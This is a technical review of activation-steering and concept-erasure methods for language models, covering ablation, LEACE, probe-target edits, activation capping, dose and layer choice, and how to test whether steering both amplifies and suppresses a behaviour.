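Suppose the later layers turn a higher coordinate into friendlier wording. Ablation sets the coordinate to 0, so its effect depends on where the friendly and hostile means lie. If the friendly mean is 9 and the hostile mean is 5, ablation moves both groups to 5 below the hostile mean, which is more than the gap of 4 between the means. If the means are 1 and −3, it moves the friendly group only a quarter of the way to the hostile mean and makes the hostile group friendlier. If they are −5 and −9, ablation intended to remove friendliness makes every reply friendlier than the typical friendly one.

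In the toy model with Δμ = (3, 4), the class means had coordinates of 4.8 and −0.2. Zero happened to lie next to the hostile mean, so ablation roughly removed the behaviour. Marshall and colleagues argue that this should not be expected in general, because the typical level of most behaviours is not "none" and typical activations often lie far from the origin. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found that last-layer activations cluster far from the origin, so plain ablation also alters ordinary text when the direction overlaps with the cluster's average.

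The engineers can check for this problem before generating any text. They already have the average activation of each class, and its dot product with v gives that class's coordinate. If the coordinate they want is far from zero, plain ablation is the wrong edit.

### Setting the coordinate to a reference value

Affine ablation replaces zero with a reference value r that the engineers choose:

h′ = h − (v·h)v + rv, so c′ = r.

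If r is the hostile mean, the friendly group's average falls by 4 and the hostile group's average doesn't change. This holds in all three rows of the table because the edit is now relative to a point taken from the data instead of the origin. If r is the friendly mean, the hostile group's average rises by 4 and the friendly group's doesn't change. Unlike plain ablation, affine ablation therefore lets us choose which way to shift the activations along v, and we do so by choosing r.

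Marshall and colleagues derive a version with a dial. They ask for an edit with a parameter α such that α = 0 puts the average coordinate at the mean of the examples without the behaviour, and α = 1 puts it at the mean of the examples with it. For friendliness the result is

c′ = c_hostile + α(c_friendly − c_hostile).

With means of 9 and 5, α = 0.5 sets every reply's component along the direction to 7, and α = 1.5 sets it to 11. The full formula subtracts the current component, adds the component of the reference point and then adds αΔμ. Activation addition uses only the last step, and plain ablation uses only the first.

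The methods differ in what α = 0 does. In activation addition, it leaves the model unchanged. If one ablates and then adds αv, it leaves the coordinate at the origin, where the level of the behaviour is unknown. In affine ablation, it gives the average level of the behaviour in a known group of examples. In a recurrent language model of the RWKV family, plain ablation produced nonsense, whereas affine ablation produced coherent text.

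Unlike addition, setting the coordinate gives every edited activation the same value along v, so the later layers can no longer use any variation along v, including variation unrelated to tone. A support model should probably sound warmer when a customer reports a bereavement than when one asks for an invoice number, and a fixed coordinate works against this. Marshall and colleagues accept that addition may be preferable for biasing a model towards a behaviour instead of fixing the behaviour's level.

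Not every affine method has an adjustable strength. The one that Siu and colleagues test uses the mean of the negative class as its reference and has no coefficient, so it can set one level but cannot both strengthen and weaken the behaviour.

### Removing the mean difference or the probe

Researchers also use ablation to erase information, so that nothing downstream can distinguish friendly from hostile activations. The choice of vector matters a great deal for this purpose, as shown by the earlier example, where Δμ = (4, 1), the variances are 100 and 1, and the probe weights are w = (0.04, 1).

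Projecting out Δμ makes the two class means equal, because Δμ is the whole difference between them. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) considers classifiers with a linear score, w·h + b, and convex losses, such as squared error and the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. It proves that the lowest average loss these classifiers can achieve is that of a constant guess exactly when the class means are equal.

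If the friendly and hostile replies have the same mean activation, a linear classifier with a convex loss can do no better than one that ignores the activation. Both groups then have the same average score, whatever the weights. Because the loss is convex, each group's average loss is at least the loss at that score, so a classifier that gave every reply that score would do at least as well. If the means differ, putting some weight on the difference lowers the cross-entropy, so a linear classifier does have an advantage.

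Projecting out the probe leaves the classes nearly as far apart as before. The cosine between w and Δμ is 0.28, so the projection removes only a small part of the gap:

remaining gap / original gap = √(1 − 0.28²) = 0.96.

After the projection, the best remaining linear score separates the class means by 0.40 standard deviations, down from 1.08. This makes the classes much harder to tell apart, but the distance between their means has shrunk by only 4%. If the later layers respond to that distance, they still receive nearly all of it.

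Erasing a concept by projecting out probes requires training a new probe after each projection, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. Belrose and colleagues tried it on parts of speech in BERT, an older Google language model. After twenty rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Making the class means equal required removing only 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of categories.

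Projecting out Δμ has a disadvantage of its own. In the example, 93% of the within-class variance lies along Δμ, most of it due to the noisy first entry. Ablation flattens all of it. LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues derive, makes the class means equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For two classes their formula becomes

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ)]Δμ,

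where μ is the overall mean and w is the Fisher discriminant. The probe measures how much to remove, and the edit removes it along the mean difference. With classes of equal size, the average squared change in the example is 18.9, against 98.4 for projecting out Δμ at right angles, even when that projection also starts from the overall mean.

The difference also shows up in real models. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B and measured how many bits per byte the model needed to predict text. LEACE raised the figure from 0.69 to 1.73. An older method, which also makes the class means equal but ignores the overall mean and the correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. LEACE and the older method achieve the same linear erasure, so the extra damage from the older one must come from how it edits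 the activations.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of concept erasure, notes that when two classes have equal means, a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept and a linear score may still rank the classes better than chance. Suppose every friendly reply scores 0, while 80% of hostile replies score −1 and 20% score 4. Both groups average 0, yet a random friendly reply scores higher than a random hostile one 80% of the time, an AUROC of 0.8. The theorem also applies only to activations at the edited site. Later layers are nonlinear and may make the difference linearly readable again.

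Erasure also does not determine how the model behaves. Plain ablation moves both classes to a coordinate of zero, LEACE moves their averages to the overall mean, and affine ablation can move them to the hostile mean. After any of these edits, a linear classifier has no advantage in telling the classes apart, but the model's replies may differ considerably depending on which edit is used. In preliminary experiments, Marshall and colleagues found that more sophisticated erasure methods such as LEACE did not give them more consistent control and often made it worse.

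### Moving a probe's score to a target

Addition shifts the coordinate regardless of its current value, while affine ablation overwrites that value. Several intermediate methods measure the current value and change it only as much as necessary.

Suppose a probe gives the score w·h + b and the engineers want it to equal t. An edit u changes the score by w·u. Any part of u at right angles to w makes the edit longer without changing the score, so the shortest edit lies along w. Solving for its length gives

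u = [(t − b − w·h) / ‖w‖²] w.

This is probe steering with a strength calculated separately for each activation. Along w, it is affine ablation with a reference value taken from the probe's scale.

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) uses this edit to keep the score within a band. It lowers scores above the band to the upper bound, raises scores below it to the lower bound, and leaves scores inside it unchanged. If the two bounds are equal, it sets every score to that value. For a logistic probe, users specify the bounds as probabilities and convert them to scores.

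The earlier probe has w = (2, 0), and setting b = −5 puts the boundary midway between the class averages. The half-written reply h = (2, 1) scores −1, which corresponds to a 27% probability of being friendly. To reach 90%, the score must rise by 3.2, to 2.2. The edit is therefore (3.2/4) × (2, 0) = (1.6, 0), and the reply becomes (3.6, 1). A reply already at 95% would stay as it was.

The calculation guarantees the probe's score, but not that the text will match it. Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the method on toxicity, sentiment and switching from English to Spanish, in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The probe scores always landed in the requested band, but the output covered the full range only for language. Lower targets for negative sentiment or toxicity produced fewer negative or toxic continuations, though even extreme targets did not eliminate them.

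A probe can also fail on unfamiliar text. When the prompts were code instead of prose, the average probability that Gemma's output was Spanish fell from 0.91 to 0.29, while Llama's fell only from 0.99 to 0.89. Since these edits move activations along w, they also share a weakness with probe steering, which is that the probe's direction may have little influence on what the model writes. Moving activations along the mean difference Δμ instead, and dividing by w·Δμ rather than ‖w‖², would reach the same probe score. LEACE combines the two vectors in the same way.

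*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-sided version to reduce mistakes. Its probe predicts the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the predicted error is above a threshold, the method changes the activation to lower the prediction to that threshold. Otherwise it leaves the activation alone. The paper's two-case formula is correct, but the one-line version printed below it has a maximum where a minimum belongs, so it would raise low predicted errors and leave high ones untouched.

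The method chooses the threshold using separate calibration data. With K candidate thresholds, N examples and an accepted risk δ of being wrong, a candidate qualifies only if it improves accuracy by more than √(log(2K/δ)/(2N)). For 10 candidates, 1,000 examples and a 1% risk, that is 6.2 percentage points. If no candidate qualifies, the method applies no steering. This is a sensible safeguard, though with a small calibration set it will also reject thresholds that give a modest real improvement.

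The method's effectiveness for other purposes is less clear. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared it with a rival approach that adjusts the strength of existing steering methods. The method of Hedström and colleagues gave a worse trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving general knowledge in most settings, with the largest gaps in two Qwen models. However, the comparison comes from the developers of the rival approach, and Hedström and colleagues designed their method to reduce errors, not toxicity.

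A simpler option is to keep a fixed shift and let a detector switch it on or off, as Sadeghi and Becker did for abstention. For the same loss of correct answers, this turned more of the uncertain errors into abstentions than a weaker shift applied everywhere. Abstention on these errors rose by 29 percentage points with the detector and 25 without it in Llama, 25 and 12 in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma.

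### Keeping a coordinate within its normal range

Activation capping applies the idea of a threshold directly to the coordinate, without a probe. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to stop chat models from drifting out of their usual helpful character during long or emotional conversations. The direction v is a mean difference, the average activation of the model as its default assistant minus its average activation when playing other characters. The edit is

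h′ = h − min(v·h − τ, 0)v,

where τ is the lowest coordinate allowed. If c is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing happens. If c is below τ, the edit raises it to τ, so c′ = max(c, τ). Replacing the minimum with a maximum turns the floor into a ceiling.

For the support model with class means of 9 and 5, a floor of 7 would raise a typical hostile reply from 5 to 7 and leave a typical friendly one at 9. Adding α = 2 would also raise the hostile reply to 7, but it would raise the friendly one to 11.

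To choose τ, Lu and colleagues collected 912,000 responses in which the model acted either as the assistant or as another character. They tried setting τ to the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the coordinate. The 25th gave the best balance between reducing harmful answers and preserving ability, and was close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. They needed to cap several neighbouring layers at once to see a useful effect.

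With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that exploit role-play, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose those settings because they did well on the same kinds of measure, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

A threshold is based on the normal range of the texts used to estimate it, and other texts may have a different range. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) examined this in Qwen3-32B, one of the models Lu and colleagues had capped. They measured the average coordinate of the model's default state along the English direction in 31 languages. Only the English average was above the English threshold. The other 30 were below it, so in those languages the cap would change the model even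 when it was behaving normally. The shortfall tended to be larger for languages with less text on the web.

The direction also varied by language. Yoo and colleagues estimated it separately in each language and found cosine similarities with the English direction from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Two independent English estimates had a similarity of 0.97, so estimation noise explains little of the difference. Yoo and colleagues did not test how the English cap affects replies in other languages, and no human had checked the machine translations they used. Even so, a company with customers in several languages should measure the normal range in each before setting a common floor.

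### The operations side by side

In the table, c is the coordinate before the edit. "Sign" means that the operation can push the coordinate up or down, depending on its setting.

| Operation | Result | Dose | Sign | Dependence on the input | What must be estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | c + α | Size of α | Yes, the sign of α | None | v and a suitable α |
| Addition with a detector | c + α if the detector fires, otherwise c | Size of α | Yes, the sign of α | On or off | v, α, the detector and its threshold |
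| Directional ablation | 0 | None | No | Shift of −c | v |
| Affine ablation | r | Choice of r | Yes, through r | Shift of r − c | v and the class means |
| LEACE | Class means become equal | None | No | Grows with the probe score's distance from its average | Δμ, the overall mean and the covariance |
| Probe-target edit | Probe score moves into a band | Choice of bounds | Yes, through the bounds | None inside the band, otherwise the distance to the nearer bound | The probe and the bounds |
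| Activation capping | max(c, τ) or min(c, τ) | Choice of τ | Yes, floor or ceiling | Only inputs beyond τ move | v and the normal range of c |

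## Setting the strength, layer and token positions

After choosing a vector and an operation, engineers still have to decide how strongly to apply the edit, at which layers, and on which tokens. A poor setting can make a good method look useless, and papers that compare methods often use different settings for each one.

### Units for the dose

The effect of a given α depends on the length of the vector it multiplies and the length of the activation it changes. In most current models, each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so the ratio of the two lengths matters more than either length alone. A vector of length 5 changes an activation of length 50 by a tenth, but one of length 400 by just over a hundredth.

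*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, added unit vectors with α = 60 in a Qwen model and α = 2 in a Llama model. The qualitative effects were the same because both settings were the same fraction of the typical activation length. In Qwen, that length was about 430 at the edited layer, so the added vector was 14% as long. The paper attributes this large length to compressing the weights to four bits each and gives about 50 for 16-bit models. It would be surprising if compression alone caused such a large increase, but either way, α = 60 means little outside that setup.

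Setting strength in raw units can also produce a false finding. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters toward concepts such as Paris. When they added the raw mean-difference vector with the same coefficient and at the same relative depth in every model, larger models seemed easier to steer. But the vector's length ranged from 12 to 27% of the activation's, with no regular relation to model size, so the relative strength differed between models. When they set the strength as a fraction of activation length and chose the strength and layer on separate concepts, they found no significant trend. The estimated slope was still positive, and its confidence interval includes a moderate rise. Changing the measure of success, or the way of choosing the layer and strength, also removed the apparent trend.

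Strength can also be measured in class gaps instead of activation lengths. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that reads both images and text, uses this unit, so α = 1 adds the mean difference between the classes once. At the edited layers, the activations were 244 to 391 long and the mean differences only 33 to 59. If α = 1 had meant one full activation length, the edit would have been about seven times as long as the mean difference. Both units are easy to report. The activation-length unit allows comparisons between layers and models, and the class-gap unit shows whether an edit stays within the range of real examples.

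*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) goes further and scales the added vector to the length of each token's own activation. It also points out that methods which don't add a vector have no directly comparable setting. Ablation is one of them, but its dose can at least be calculated afterwards. As a fraction of the activation's length, it is

|v·h| / ‖h‖,

the absolute cosine between the activation and the direction. If activations are 50 long and the friendly and hostile replies have average coordinates of 9 and 5, ablation removes about 18% and 10%. Adding 4 units along v changes both groups by 8%. A comparison between these two edits varies the dose as well as the operation.

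The same arithmetic weakens a common control for ablation, which is to project out a random direction and show that the model's behaviour doesn't change. The average squared cosine between a random unit vector in d dimensions and any activation is 1/d. With 4,096 dimensions the typical cosine is therefore 1/64, so ablation removes about 0.8 units from an activation of length 50, compared with 9 units along the friendliness direction. An edit that small would probably have no effect, whatever the direction represented. A stricter control would subtract the same amount as the real ablation, v·h, but along the random direction.

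### Angle and length

Even within one model and layer, a fixed α has different effects on different tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate two things that addition changes together: the activation's angle to the direction v and its length. If c is the coordinate v·h, adding αv changes the cosine from c/‖h‖ to

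(c + α) / √(‖h‖² + 2αc + α²),

where the denominator is the new length. Take two tokens whose activations both have a cosine of 0.10 with v, one of length 50 and one of length 100. Adding 20 units raises the first cosine to 0.45 and the second to only 0.29. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation lengths vary much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, so a fixed α gives the least even dose there.

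To find out whether an activation's angle or its length encodes a concept, researchers trained probes on the full activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. They tested truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on the scaled activations performed almost as well as those trained on the full activations, while probes trained on the lengths alone performed near chance.

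Several newer methods rotate the activation toward v at constant length, which shrinks the part of the activation at right angles to v. Going from a cosine of 0.1 to 0.7 shrinks that part by 28%. Addition can reach the same cosine while leaving that part intact, but it makes the activation 39% longer. At high strengths, rotation raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and lowered accuracy on a knowledge test far more than addition did. Making the rotated activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 at a cosine of 0.7 and changed the task scores by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

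Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong rotation leaves too little room for other information, and the 28% figure fits that explanation. They steered at only one layer per model, three quarters of the way up, and always with a mean difference. Still, two methods can push a concept equally far but damage the text to very different degrees, and a single α doesn't show why.

### What happens as the strength rises

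More strength does not always produce more of the behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why with a simplified language model, in which a linear map turns one vector per context into scores for the next token. Steering along the mean difference at strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)), and the model then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. M(z) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the token is after the friendly examples than after the hostile ones.

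A small increase in α changes the log-probability of z at the rate

M(z) − (average of M over the model's current predictions).

As α grows, the predictions shift toward tokens with high M, so the average rises. A token gains probability until the average overtakes its own M, and then loses it again. Only the tokens with the highest M of all keep gaining. Suppose a support reply has reached "We are" and the model is choosing among three words:

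| Next word | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| able | 0 | 90% | 51% | 9% | 0% |
| happy | 2 | 9% | 38% | 50% | 14% |
| delighted | 3 | 1% | 11% | 41% | 86% |

At α = 2 the model uses both warm words, but at α = 4 it almost always uses the same one. The α at which the probability of "happy" peaks depends on the starting probabilities, so the best α differs between prompts. Real contexts are more complicated than this simplified model, but the researchers observed the same rise and fall in tests on eleven language models.

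Scores for whole replies follow a similar curve. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours by adding mean differences at layer 15, with coefficients from 1 to 20. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, for coherence and for relevance to the question. For most behaviours, the trait score rose at low coefficients and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. A few formatting habits instead benefited from stronger steering.

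Over all trials, steered replies averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for replies to a prompt that asked for the behaviour. Strengths beyond the peak probably pull the steering averages down, so a well-chosen coefficient would reduce quality less than this gap implies. Results also depended on the type of behaviour. Steering matched prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 for the same model), but scored 51.4 against 89.1 on imitating public figures. Imitating Marie Curie, for example, requires facts about her life, which a fixed vector does not easily supply.

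Bas and Novak found no correlation between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked (r = −0.045), so this distance does not seem to be a useful guide to the right coefficient. Larger contrast sets did help in the case they show, a vegan persona, where the vectors worked at higher coefficients before the text broke down. A likely reason is that a small contrast set leaves more noise in the vector, and the coefficient amplifies the noise along with the behaviour.

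Wu, Zhao and Chen also found a peak, at low to intermediate strengths, after converting to relative units. If one method peaks at 10% of the activation length and another at 30%, testing both at either strength favours the method that peaks there. Comparing the methods at their best requires testing each over a range of strengths.

### One vector, four tasks

Everything above assumes that α controls the strength of a single behaviour, which is only roughly true and only up to a limit. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a vector for which this assumption fails. He used gradient descent to train one direction that steered a model toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different strengths. Each strength produced only its own task. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered toward a different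 task, while their sum steered toward an unrelated third.

The first experiment tests the assumption that a longer vector along a direction means more of the same concept, which is called intensity as scaling. A linear model would have to behave this way. In a transformer, later layers process the edited activation through nonlinear functions, which can respond quite differently to a vector of length 10 than to one of length 5.

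Hewitt optimised the vector to have this property, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary friendliness vector has a different effect at higher strength. He anticipates this objection and replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, that trained vectors steer better, and that anyone who thinks mean differences are more natural should define "natural". His reply is persuasive that there is no guarantee, since nothing about a transformer forces a larger α to produce more of the same effect. But a vector built as a counterexample can't show how often this happens with ordinary vectors.

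The engineers can rely on α to change behaviour predictably only within the range they have tested. If replies are warmer at α = 1 and warmer still at α = 2, the engineers have no basis for assuming that α = 4 will increase the warmth further. They should read replies at every strength they plan to use, because a judge that scores only friendliness would not detect a new behaviour.

### Pushes far larger than natural changes

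A successful edit can also lie far outside anything the model does on its own. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. The tasks were changing present-tense verbs to the past tense (in Qwen) and translating English words into Spanish (in Llama).

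For each of 64 new test questions per model, the researchers wrote a correct prompt with ten worked examples and a shuffled prompt that paired the same inputs with the wrong outputs. The natural change is the difference between the two prompts' activations at the final token. The researchers ran the model on the shuffled prompt, edited the final token's activation, and measured how far the edit moved the log-probability margin toward the right answer. As a reference, they copied in the activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every layer after it, which made the model choose the right answer every time.

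| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Effect in Qwen | Effect in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Correct activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At full strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When it was scaled down to the size of a natural change, it had almost no effect. So the vector cannot have worked by restoring the activation that a correct prompt would have produced at that layer.

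Pushes this large need to be compared with other vectors of the same length, because any of them might work. In Llama, four other directions of equal length did not reproduce the effect, with results between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, three structured alternatives, one of them the vector for a different task, had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, slightly more than the intended vector. A random direction reached 0.18.

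These results cover one task and one early layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. Copying the entire correct activation into that layer also failed, so the layer may hold little of what the model needs for the task. A mean difference added with α = 1 has a natural size by construction, and these results don't imply that it must fail at a better layer.

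Checking each entry of a steered activation separately can miss a large shift along v. *Rule vs. Consequence* used this kind of check and found that 94% of entries stayed within three standard deviations of their usual values. A push of length 64, spread evenly over 4,096 entries, moves each one by only 1. If every entry has a standard deviation of 1, few will look unusual. If the coordinate along v also has a standard deviation of 1, the same push moves it by 64 standard deviations. Comparing v·h with its normal range in each class is a more sensitive test.

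### One layer or every layer

Researchers often add a vector at one layer but repeat an ablation at every layer, because later layers can add the ablated component back. Suppose the coordinate along v is 6 at layer 14 and later layers add another 8. Ablating only at layer 14 removes the 6, but the later layers can still add the 8. Projecting v out after every layer leaves 0. An added vector normally carries over to later layers, so adding it at one layer can be enough.

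Ablating a direction twice in a row has the same effect as ablating it once, because the coordinate is already zero. But additions accumulate, so subtracting 6 at each of ten layers removes 60 in total. Anyone who adds at several layers therefore has to reduce α.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) estimated a direction at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and, for this reason, projected it out at all 80 layers. The number of replies that the paper classes as derailed fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Some derailed replies remained, which suggests that the direction accounts for most of the behaviour but not all of it.

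The usual comparison is thus between addition at one layer and ablation at many. If ablation works better, the cause could be the removal or the wider coverage. Coverage alone can matter a lot. When Shih and colleagues copied in the correct activations at one layer, it had almost no effect, but copying them in at that layer and every later one solved the task completely. A fair test would run addition and ablation each at one layer and at all layers, holding the total amount added constant.

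Probe accuracy can be a misleading guide to choosing a single layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that on a bracket-matching task, every architecture it trained reached perfect probe accuracy at two to four consecutive layers. Which of the tied layers was picked as "best" changed with the random seed, and this changed the measured effect of ablation. The paper therefore ablates at each layer in turn and compares the result with ablating random directions at that layer. Probe accuracy can also mislead when there are no ties. In Sadeghi and Becker's Llama results, truthfulness was still readable at layers where steering had stopped working.

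No fixed depth suits every model or measure. Wu, Zhao and Chen used held-out performance to select a layer, which was about 80% of the way up in every Qwen3 model they tried up to 14 billion parameters. They had first picked a layer two-thirds of the way up by hand and added a vector as long as the activation itself. With those settings, the share of concepts that passed their tests ranged from 25 to 88% across models, compared with 71 to 100% with the selected settings. They measured the probability of particular words, such as those associated with Paris, which may favour layers close to the output. Studies that measure choices between whole answers tend to find that earlier layers work best.

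### Which tokens to edit

The edit can apply to the last token of the prompt, to every token of the reply, or to both the prompt and the reply. Shih and colleagues edited only the final prompt token, while Aparin and Gaintseva edited every position during generation. With the same α, a 300-token reply involves one edit in the first case and about 300 in the second. Each edit acts on a different token, so the effects don't simply add up, but they can build up through attention as the reply grows.

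The first token of the prompt needs separate treatment. Aparin and Gaintseva found that in Llama and Qwen models, its activation lengths differ markedly from those of other tokens because many attention heads attend to it by default. Including it when calculating the typical activation length can distort the steering strength at all the other tokens.

The choice of token positions also affects what an evaluation measures. An edit that starts at the answer acts on only one position when the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter. In a written reply, it acts at every new token. A strength that looks safe on multiple-choice questions may therefore be too high for conversation.

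### Choosing settings under a capability budget

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives a procedure for making these choices in activation addition. The study covers seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, Raj rescales the seven mean differences to their average length, so α = 1 shifts activations by the average distance between class means at that layer.

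Raj starts with the layer, scanning all layers at α = −1 and α = 1 to find the one where the two settings differ most. Raj then tests nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around it and selects the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. The selected layer was 35 to 52% of the way up in the two Llama models and Mistral, and 63 to 70% in Qwen2.5.

Raj chooses the coefficient α second. For each direction of steering, Raj picks the value that gives the largest gain while keeping the loss in accuracy within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three tests, which cover academic knowledge, science questions and everyday common sense. Raj measures the loss by the pessimistic end of a confidence interval rather than the average change. If no value qualifies, α stays at 0. Raj then fixes the settings and tests them on new questions.

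Across the 109 distinct settings that did steer the model, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.124 on new questions, almost the same as the 0.125 on the questions used for selection. Since α never exceeded 2, these gains came from changes to the activations of roughly natural size, unlike those in Shih and colleagues' experiment.

The budgets held up less well than the gains:

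| Budget (percentage points) | Settings with α ≠ 0, out of 56 | Kept both the gain and the budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Sampling noise explains part of the failure at the strictest budget, 1 point. If an edit makes 3% of the answers on a 1,500-question test right and another 3% wrong, accuracy doesn't change, but the confidence interval for the change still extends more than a point below zero. Raj acknowledges that a harmless edit can fail this budget as a result.

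Three controls test whether a vector's effect depends on its direction or only on the disturbance it causes. Raj replaced each vector with random directions of the same length, with mean differences computed after randomly swapping the labels within pairs, and with random directions scaled to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. For every model and control, the average gain was between −0.011 and 0.014. These averages are weak evidence, because a random direction is equally likely to point either way, so large effects of opposite sign cancel. Better evidence is that the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its 20 substitutes in 96% of settings against random directions of equal length, in 84% against those with equal side effects, and in 72.5% against vectors from shuffled labels. The direction clearly matters, though in some settings a vector from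 shuffled labels could do about as well.

A budget limits damage only on the measure used to define it. With the 3-point settings, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and it rose more at larger relative doses. Accuracy on school mathematics problems, which the model solves in writing, fell by 10 percentage points on average, but each setting was tested on 64 problems, so most of the individual drops could be due to chance.

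Steering also affected written replies less predictably than multiple-choice answers. On a judge's scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy averaged 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 whether Raj used negative or positive steering.

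## Testing whether a method both amplifies and suppresses

A method gives bidirectional control if it can raise a behaviour above the unedited model's level and also lower it below that level. Testing this means comparing both positive and negative steering with the unedited model. Comparing strong positive steering only with strong negative steering doesn't show whether the method does both. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which steers a model along a direction for correct answers, found a gap of 9.1 percentage points between the two ends of its range. That gap could be a rise of 4.1 points and a fall of 5, or a fall of 9.1 points and no rise.

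A fitted slope can hide the same problem. If a behaviour scores −1, 0 and 1 at α = −1, 0 and 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. Scores of −2, 0 and 0 give the same slope, although positive steering had no effect. Both signs can even change the behaviour in the same direction, as when Raj's edits raised hallucination with either sign.

### The steps in order

1. Run the unedited model on every test prompt and score its replies. *From Behavior to Mechanism* does this with α set to 0 in the steering software, which also reveals any difference between that software and the system that produced the original replies. It uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so replies don't vary by chance. With random sampling, each prompt needs several replies per setting.

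2. Sweep the strength on both sides of zero, with several values on each side. Directional ablation contributes only one point. Each setting needs enough replies to make a trend visible. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used 60 per setting in seven models and found small changes in the rate of wrong answers, with no steady rise or fall. At a rate near 50%, 60 replies give a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so two settings can easily differ by 10 points through chance.

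3. Score the replies blind. Mix the replies from all settings, remove anything that identifies the setting, and give them to the same judge. Have people score a sample as well, to check the judge. The judge should also rate fluency, because it may mistake nonsense for the target behaviour.

4. Repeat the sweep with random directions, matched to the real vector in size or, better, in side effect.

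5. Measure side effects separately for positive and negative steering. If making replies friendlier costs 1 point of accuracy and making them less friendly costs 8, the method works in both directions but may be usable in only one.

6. Fix all the settings, then repeat the test once on prompts that played no part in choosing them. Some of these should differ in kind from the earlier ones, for example by including a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its model) or a user who asks for the opposite tone.

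Judge models vary enough in how well they agree with people to make the human check in step 3 worthwhile. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), people scored 180 replies without knowing how the model had been steered, and their scores correlated at 0.93 with those of a panel of three judge models. But in *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), a single judge model scored only 0.56 on a measure of agreement with human labels. The researchers had required at least 0.80, so they based their main conclusions on the human ratings.

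*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) keeps a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of its 32 replies score at least 1 out of 2 for fluency. Without such a rule, a high strength can appear to cause hallucination when it has only made the text incoherent.

### Floor and ceiling effects

Suppose a judge rates agreeableness from 1 to 5 and the unedited model averages 4.6. Steering can raise that score by at most 0.4 but lower it by as much as 3.6. If positive steering takes the model to 4.9 and negative steering takes it to 3.1, the score has risen by 0.3 and fallen by 1.5. The fall is five times as large, but it used only 42% of the available range, while the rise used 75%. This test can't show whether the method is better at amplifying or suppressing agreeableness, because the scale can't register a rise of more than 0.4.

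Real comparisons have the same problem. Hundia and colleagues steered three models toward five behaviours and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Gemma chose the smaller but earlier reward on 24% of questions before steering and 98% after. Llama chose the answer that accepts human correction on 86% of questions before steering and 100% after. The gains were 74 and 14 percentage points, but the largest possible gains were 76 and 14.

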